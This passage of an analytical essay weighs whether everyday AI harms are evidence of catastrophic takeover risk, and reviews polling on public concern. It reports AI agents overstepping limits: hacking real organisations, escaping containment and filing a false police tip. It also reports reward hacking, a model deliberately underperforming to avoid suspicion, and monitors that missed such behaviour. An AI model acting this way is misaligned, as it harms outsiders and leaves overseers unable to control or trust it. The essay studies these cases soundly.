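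Their main reason is that people are slow to use AI where mistakes would be dangerous. A new method may appear suddenly, but companies then have to build products with it, and organisations have to test those products and change their own practices. A tool for detecting sepsis from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. Institutions can also respond when something does go wrong. After the sudden stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs, such as automatic halts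 in trading.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same institutions would deal with both ordinary harms and catastrophic risks, so ordinary harms are better evidence about catastrophe than Carlsmith's argument suggests. Waymo's low crash rate and the money that police recovered in Singapore would be reasons to expect people to manage more powerful systems too, though the steady rise in fraud losses would be a reason to doubt it.

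In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue for resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. For years, automated tools have been better than any human at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them to repair their own systems, and security improved. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could shut down major websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either, and they want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves.

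Slow adoption protects people from systems they don't yet trust, but Carlsmith worries about a system that has earned their trust by being useful and passing every test. A hospital that found faults in a sepsis tool would stop using it, but one that saw nothing wrong for five years would give the tool more responsibility, which is what a misaligned agent willing to wait would want. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing their view that AI will spread slowly and denying that people can rely on controlling systems whose goals are wrong.

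The disagreement also concerns when the danger begins. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly when people use AI, so faster progress in the laboratory matters less. Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be beyond human control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel's interview discussed why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled in speed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this slow adoption of a fast-moving technology, but it would offer little protection if an agent could escape before anyone had adopted it.

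Their 2026 essay discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons used by people, not misaligned agents, but its remedies would also help against such agents. According to Carlsmith, an agent that wanted power would probably need money, computers and human helpers, and better-protected banks and electrical grids would make these harder to get. Resilience is therefore a good reason to assign a lower probability to premise 5, humanity's permanent loss of power. It gives little reason to do the same for premise 3, because a well-defended electrical grid doesn't make an agent's goals any safer.

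### Christiano's reasons for worry

Christiano is far more worried about a takeover than Carlsmith was, so his views are a useful test of whether people who expect one rely on ordinary harms. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. In Patel's interview, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

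Christiano also told his audience in Toronto that, for most of them, the most likely cause of death was "an AI accident", by which he meant an AI takeover. The remark became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, and a newspaper reader might take it for a prediction about cars or medical advice. Christiano had found the previous three to six months extremely alarming, but he was not extrapolating from deaths or thefts.

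His main reason is reward hacking. Shivaune Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If the grader can't tell whether a model has fixed a program or tampered with the tests, training rewards both equally. When developers catch the tampering and penalise it, the model may learn to stop, or to tamper in ways they don't catch. Carlsmith similarly argued that penalising the lies trainers detect may teach a system only to avoid detection.

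This is evidence for premise 3, because it suggests that developers can produce a useful system without giving it the goals they intended. The further claim that such a system would seek power again depends on instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal is a high score has a reason to control whatever sets the score, and to stop people from correcting it. Thorstad could reasonably answer that cheating on a test is very different from overthrowing a government, and that better grading might stop the cheating. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

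His forecast also depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he thinks developers can't pause safely because their security is too poor to stop someone from stealing a model in the meantime. Someone who expected progress to take decades could share his concern about reward hacking and still give a much lower figure. Ending AI-enabled fraud would do little to weaken his argument about either reward hacking or speed.

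## Incidents in which AI agents worked around restrictions

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their agents got past restrictions without being asked to. The known damage was small, but the mechanism was closer to that of a takeover than in any fraud or car crash, because the systems did things that neither their developers nor their users wanted. Anyone who thinks ordinary harms are weak evidence about catastrophe therefore has to explain these cases. Their strength as evidence depends on whether an agent made a mistake or knowingly crossed a limit to pursue its task, how often agents in the same position did nothing wrong, and whether more capable agents knowingly cross limits more often.

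### A false tip about a murder

In an automated exercise on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the page's form as a possible witness and wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

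Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that these rules did not forbid submitting forms. A person would have known without a rule that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong, but the model most likely treated the form as one more thing to fill in. The lie gained it nothing beyond a completed exercise, and a more capable model would probably have seen the problem. This looks like an accident caused by poor judgement, and such accidents should become rarer as models improve.

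Poor judgement is a less convincing explanation for the other behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it reached data that the owner had restricted to paying or registered users, or got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A demand for payment is hard to mistake for permission, so in these cases Claude came closer to pursuing a task despite a limit it knew about.

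Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, so the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also changed its training and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known incident became public in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to hack anything outside the test, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed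 them to target Hugging Face.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases that September. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all involved unreleased models, whose actions included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

On 20 September, four days after that disclosure, an internal research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill switch also failed. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced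 reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company made. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

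OpenAI paused work on its most valuable models for eleven days, so at least one developer will stop when an agent gets out, even if little harm results. This makes it somewhat less likely that people would let a small failure grow into a permanent loss of control. On the other hand, the September escape came about two months after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and a containment failure is stronger evidence of risk when it follows a warning.

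### Claude's attacks on real organisations

The most thorough public investigation of such incidents, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find secret information, the "flag". The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

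Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third-party systems, after it was unable to abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing malicious software in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database.

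When Anthropic first reported three of these cases in July, it said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the history of the run, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

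Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", by risking harm to complete its task. The model may not have recognized that it was breaking a restriction, but that wasn't an honest mistake, because it had interpreted the evidence to favor continuing.

The other models fit this description less well. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so much of its failure came from wrongly believing it had permission. The research model is harder to classify because it stopped by itself, but carried on in most of the runs when researchers repeated the same situation.

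According to Anthropic, none of the models tried to hide what they had done, yet it did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. In Tempe, by contrast, someone called the emergency services within about two minutes. Testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block such actions as they happen, and these reliably catch the behaviour in its tests. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

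### Runs in which nothing happened

Incident reports describe the runs that went wrong, so to judge how strong a tendency is, we also need to know how many runs had no incident.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also ran capture-the-flag exercises with Mythos 5. It had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Anthropic's searches of its own records produced very different rates:

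| Where people looked | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercises with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access (July search) | About 141,000 | 6 |
| A much wider set of Anthropic's tests and training runs (later search) | About 481 million | 7 |

These figures imply rates of about one in five, one in 23,500 and one in 69 million. The rates differ partly because Anthropic searched the largest set only for incidents at least as severe as those it already knew about. They differ mainly because nearly all of the 481 million runs gave the model no reason or means to attack anyone. Similarly, Uber's test cars all had a fault that caused harm only in particular circumstances.

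The low rates are good news for someone who wants to use Claude to write a report tomorrow. The rate in AISI's exercises is better evidence of what agents would do if they had the means to get past people, though it comes from only 43 runs of one model on one kind of task. Even in those exercises, Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports another negative result. The company searched its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for attempts to break out. In evaluations run inside its own isolation software, it found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside systems, though models did exploit mistakes in how people had set the software up. Anthropic's agents therefore mostly relied on such mistakes, whereas OpenAI's agents got past controls that were in place. The Hugging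 Face break-in is therefore the stronger evidence that an agent can defeat containment, even though Anthropic has published much more about what its own models were doing.

### Models that side with their grader

One possible source of persistence is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. Christiano fears that models learn to get high scores from the grader instead of learning to do what people want. This is hard to test, because both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what people want.

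Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. For each comparison, they trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They used documents because the model might have disbelieved an instruction that stated the preferences, or recognised it as a test.

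The effect of the grader is then a subtraction:

*effect = rate of a behaviour if the model believes the grader rewards it − rate if it believes the grader rewards the opposite*

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete a programming task. Højmark and colleagues measured how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | If it believes the grader rewards finishing | If it believes the grader rewards honesty | Effect |
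|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty was real but depended on that belief, so nobody could count on it where there was no grader or where the grader was easy to fool.

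The pattern also appeared when the researchers repeated the exercise with matters of programming style where nothing was at stake, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Training made much less difference when the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and the law. The increase in siding with the grader was smaller in two of the four main tests, and uncertain or absent for some of the comparisons.

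Models that other researchers had trained to cheat were even more sensitive to the grader. In a test of style, training to cheat raised the grader's average effect from 33 to 86 points in an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Learning to cheat can apparently make a model more sensitive to its grader in general, though the size of the increase varies widely.

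This experiment is the best evidence that some agents knowingly violate limits. In one transcript, the late version of o3 called its plan a broken promise and carried it out anyway, though the researchers picked that example because it was striking. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that developers give models before release, and their beliefs about the grader were artificial.

Højmark and colleagues' measure also gives the same result for a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification and protect some other aim. This gap matters more for the argument about catastrophe, because the takeover scenario, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, requires the second kind of model.

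### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where each can read what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn from one another to cheat. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid set the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

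Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it, while an agent that cheated wrote a program that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record copied the idea.

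The agents knew the rule but may well have concluded that it was no longer in force, as a new employee who is told never to use the back door might after seeing a "staff entrance" sign on it. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record without it. When Vaid examined the internal activity of a small open model, the activity for an accepted cheat was about halfway between that for no permission and that for explicit permission.

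Agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", so permission can't be the whole explanation. Seeing a working cheat showed them how to cheat as well as an attitude toward cheating.

It is less clear how far the habit spreads than one might think from the 94% figure. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the networks that worked on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks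 comes from only one programming problem.

Warnings from other agents also reduced cheating. In the networks, the share of agents that cheated reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they didn't. In teams, a warning worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came afterwards.

Carlsmith worried that copies of an agent might fail together because they share the same goals. Vaid's results suggest that something simpler, a bad example in a shared record, could be enough. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this kind of failure. However, the agents did not plan anything together, and they gained only a pass mark on a defective test.

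### Whether more capable agents do it more

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a real simulation and gave it to newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's released models, and more alignment training reduced it in an experiment. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

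These results suggest that misbehaviour does not simply grow with ability. But a rate of 30% is high for an action that could seriously harm strangers. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may be less reckless than Mythos 5, or merely better at recognising when a reckless action would do no harm. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

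Other evidence points the opposite way. More training made o3 side more with its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR, which detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so we can't conclude that Anthropic has solved the problem and OpenAI hasn't. A model's training and situation seem to matter more than its ability alone.

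More capable models can do more damage, though. Haiku 4.5 filled in a form that ended up in a spam folder, while Mythos 5 worked around obstacles for hours and reached a security company's database. If a future model worked around restrictions half as often but did a hundred times as much harm each time, the expected harm would be fifty times as great.

Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as the measures in its 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In its review of the report, published in October 2026, METR agreed that the risk had been low that July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples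 that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had access to unpublished material, so its opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's reading of the same incidents. If METR is right, the harm so far has been small mostly because agents aren't yet capable of more. That limit will disappear as models improve, and agents will become less safe unless better training or better controls have replaced it. METR says Anthropic's evidence would not be enough to rule out dangerous aims in the models, though its review doesn't show that they have such aims.

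### The case for reading less into the incidents

These incidents can also be interpreted, more mundanely, as failures of instructions and network management. The worst ones happened in tests where people had told a model to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that Anthropic had mistakenly told Claude it was offline, and that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. In Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, an outside expert named Gan says people should not be surprised if a system that is allowed to choose its own methods goes beyond what they intended. On this view, better-written instructions and a properly closed network would have prevented most of the incidents.

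Experiments raise similar doubts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described one in which Claude found that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude continued to raise the alarm after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. Researchers had constructed the scenario, and the Bureau asked what such findings can prove and what incentives a company has to publish them. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. The Bureau's questions and the researcher's reply are both reasonable. Many people would want a human employee to do what Claude did, but a system that overrules its developer when it thinks it is right can cause harm when it is wrong.

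The dull explanation accounts well for the false tip to the police and for part of Opus 4.7's behaviour, but less well for the rest. Claude reached data behind a fee although nobody had asked it to hack anything. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to confusion about the simulation, but dropped that explanation after its experiments with Mythos 5, even though misalignment was more embarrassing to admit than a badly configured network. At OpenAI, the agents got past existing controls. Closing the network would also remove only the opportunity, not the tendency to keep going, and companies will want to use agents in places where they can't close the network.

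Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Some of the models tried to stop the task. Because Anthropic examined the runs closely, this is significant evidence against the most alarming interpretation. But researchers relied partly on what the models wrote about their own reasons, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warns such accounts do not always reflect the models' motives. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

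Højmark and colleagues cite another case of concealment. A Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers to a test without permission, and it handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September also included hidden errors.

In simulated workplaces, Anthropic has seen models act on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. These cases come closest to showing a model with an aim beyond its task. But the settings were invented, so it is difficult to know whether a model was pursuing an aim of its own or playing the part the story suggested. In earlier experiments, models resorted to blackmail, which Anthropic says it has since greatly reduced.

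Whether an agent's aim outlives its task may also matter less than it seems. The attacks happened during runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A user could give an agent a lasting aim by telling it to maximise a company's profits over five years. If that agent handled obstacles as Mythos 5 did, people could be in its way for much longer than a day.

### What separates persistence from power-seeking

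The incidents support three conclusions. Agents from two leading developers sometimes put completing a task above obeying a restriction. Ordinary training can strengthen agents' tendency to follow the grader instead of the people in charge. Developers do not reliably predict such behaviour before they use a model, or notice it when it happens. Each conclusion makes it more plausible that safe agents are hard to build, which was Carlsmith's third premise. Most of the early incidents that he said should worry people have now happened.

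One detail of the Mythos 5 case resembles instrumental convergence. The model needed an email address to continue its exercise, and it needed a phone number to get one. To buy a phone number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. Nobody had given it a goal that involved money. It sought money because money was useful for finding a flag, and the thesis predicts that agents with almost any goal will do the same.

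But the model sought only what the next step required, and it stopped looking for money when it found a free alternative. Working around a restriction to finish a task doesn't by itself show that an agent is seeking power. A power-seeking agent would have reason to gather more than its task needed, keep its access afterward and make itself harder to switch off. Anthropic's investigation found no such behavior in the runs it examined, and neither Højmark and colleagues nor Vaid tested for it.

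Anna's earlier likelihood ratio of 2 was for an agent that clearly knew it was breaking an instruction. The real cases are less clear, so she might think them 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% likely in one that isn't. This would raise her estimate from 5% to about 7.3%. If she then thought similar behaviour at a second company was 95% likely in the first world and 80% likely in the second, her estimate would rise to about 8.6%. Hundreds more cases of the same kind would add little. A single well-investigated case of an agent that secretly kept its access after finishing its work, for no purpose anyone had given it, would add much more. Neither a vague instruction nor an open network would explain that behaviour.

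## How ordinary harms draw attention to AI risk

Ordinary harms seem bound to raise interest in AI, but they may not raise interest in catastrophe. Studies of other disasters also show that public attention often fades before it changes anything.

### Why some disasters change laws

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden disaster that draws more attention to a problem from citizens and politicians. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

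One of the disasters he studied was the wreck of the Exxon Valdez. On 24 March 1989, the tanker hit a charted reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Members of Congress had been proposing comprehensive oil-spill laws since the 1970s without success. Shigenaka (2020), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, describes how both houses passed a bill within eight months of the spill, while crews were still cleaning the beaches. Congress approved the final version unanimously in August 1990. The law settled who pays for a spill, created a fund for cases where the polluter can't or won't pay, and required double hulls on tankers in American waters.

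The wreck's effect came from months of pictures of oiled birds and sea otters, and from politicians already having proposals to vote on. It can't have taught experts much about the risk of tankers hitting rocks.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to damage that people couldn't see and to a political debate that was already polarised. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 was much larger than the Exxon Valdez spill, yet Congress passed no comparable law. In 2016 a federal agency tightened its rules on the equipment that seals a runaway well, but it relaxed them two years later. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to how much policy will change in response.

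In a later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland adds that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. The same could happen after AI incidents. If an agent escapes, a campaigner has reason to present the escape as the first sign of a takeover, and a developer has reason to blame it on a badly configured network. As with Three Mile Island, the public can see very little of the damage from agent incidents.

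### Whether stories about harm raise concern about catastrophe

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) uses it to explain a pattern in internet searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero in 2023 when leading researchers published a statement warning of extinction, and during that year's international summit on AI safety. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots, but searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low. The timing can't prove what caused the rise, but the pattern fits the idea that an ordinary harm can interest people in regulating AI without interesting them in catastrophe.

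*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that tested the effect of such stories more directly. It measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each read one short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Every story raised concern, and stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions with statistics. The experiment measured concern about AI risks in general, so the result doesn't show whether the deepfake story made readers more afraid of an AI takeover. The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it raised concern even though it was the only story not based on real news.

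The largest experiments test the reverse effect, whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, present harms, or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

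The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest study found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

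These results don't show whether a story about fraud makes people fear an AI takeover. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about present harms, but their analysis concentrates on the effects of the existential headlines. Their factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, separated existential risks from immediate ones. People seem to hold two distinct sets of worries, so raising one won't necessarily raise the other.

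The closest evidence that ordinary harms draw attention to AI risk comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports how conservative and liberal Americans responded to messages in favour of AI safety rules. In late July, the script justified fear of catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer regarded the catastrophic risks as implausible.

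This is useful but weak evidence. The firm does not say how many people took part, did not assign them to the two scripts at random, and changed other parts of the script too. For example, the August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The result also concerns an agent that worked around its restrictions, so we can't assume that a million-euro fraud would draw the same response.

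The incident gave people some reason for concern, but the focus group participants may not have changed their views by the right amount. A script written to persuade would probably say little about how many test runs had passed without trouble.

### What the polls of 2026 add

Concern has risen since these incidents, though polls can't show why. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has asked Americans in several surveys to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. With about 300 people in each survey, a ten-point rise is more than chance would usually produce. The group suggests that the summer's incidents and faster progress in AI may have contributed, but that is a guess. It also warns that some participants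 don't take the questions seriously.

Warnings from the industry are a rival explanation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll that followed several such warnings. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same frauds, crashes and escapes, so news of harm can't be the whole explanation. In the focus groups, liberals were more willing to believe the executives, which may explain the difference. AI may also be becoming a partisan issue, as nuclear power was by the time of Three Mile Island.

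People who worry about AI may still do little about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 American voters from just before the Hugging Face break-in. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. In September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The 27% and 73% figures aren't directly comparable, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others.

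Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would settle whether people respond to these stories as evidence or because they are vivid. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a fraud, a car crash, an agent that escaped, or nothing, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. If the fraud changed people's estimates as much as the escape did, vividness would be the explanation.

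### The dispute over distraction

Some critics think the attention is going to the wrong danger. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes as typical of the complaint. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument. Its opening premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

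- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future systems.

The other premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the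 largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Their case is good against the claim that present harms have dropped out of sight, but weaker against the claim that these harms would have received more attention if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in both subjects has grown, but that doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

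People can worry about two risks at once more easily than governments can staff work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction when it discusses Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The results are evidence against the idea that worrying about one AI risk distracts people from another, but they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

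Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers should spend most of their limited money and time on present harms, which it considers more urgent than existential risks. It still accepts that badly specified goals could make a superintelligent system dangerous, and supports continued research on alignment.

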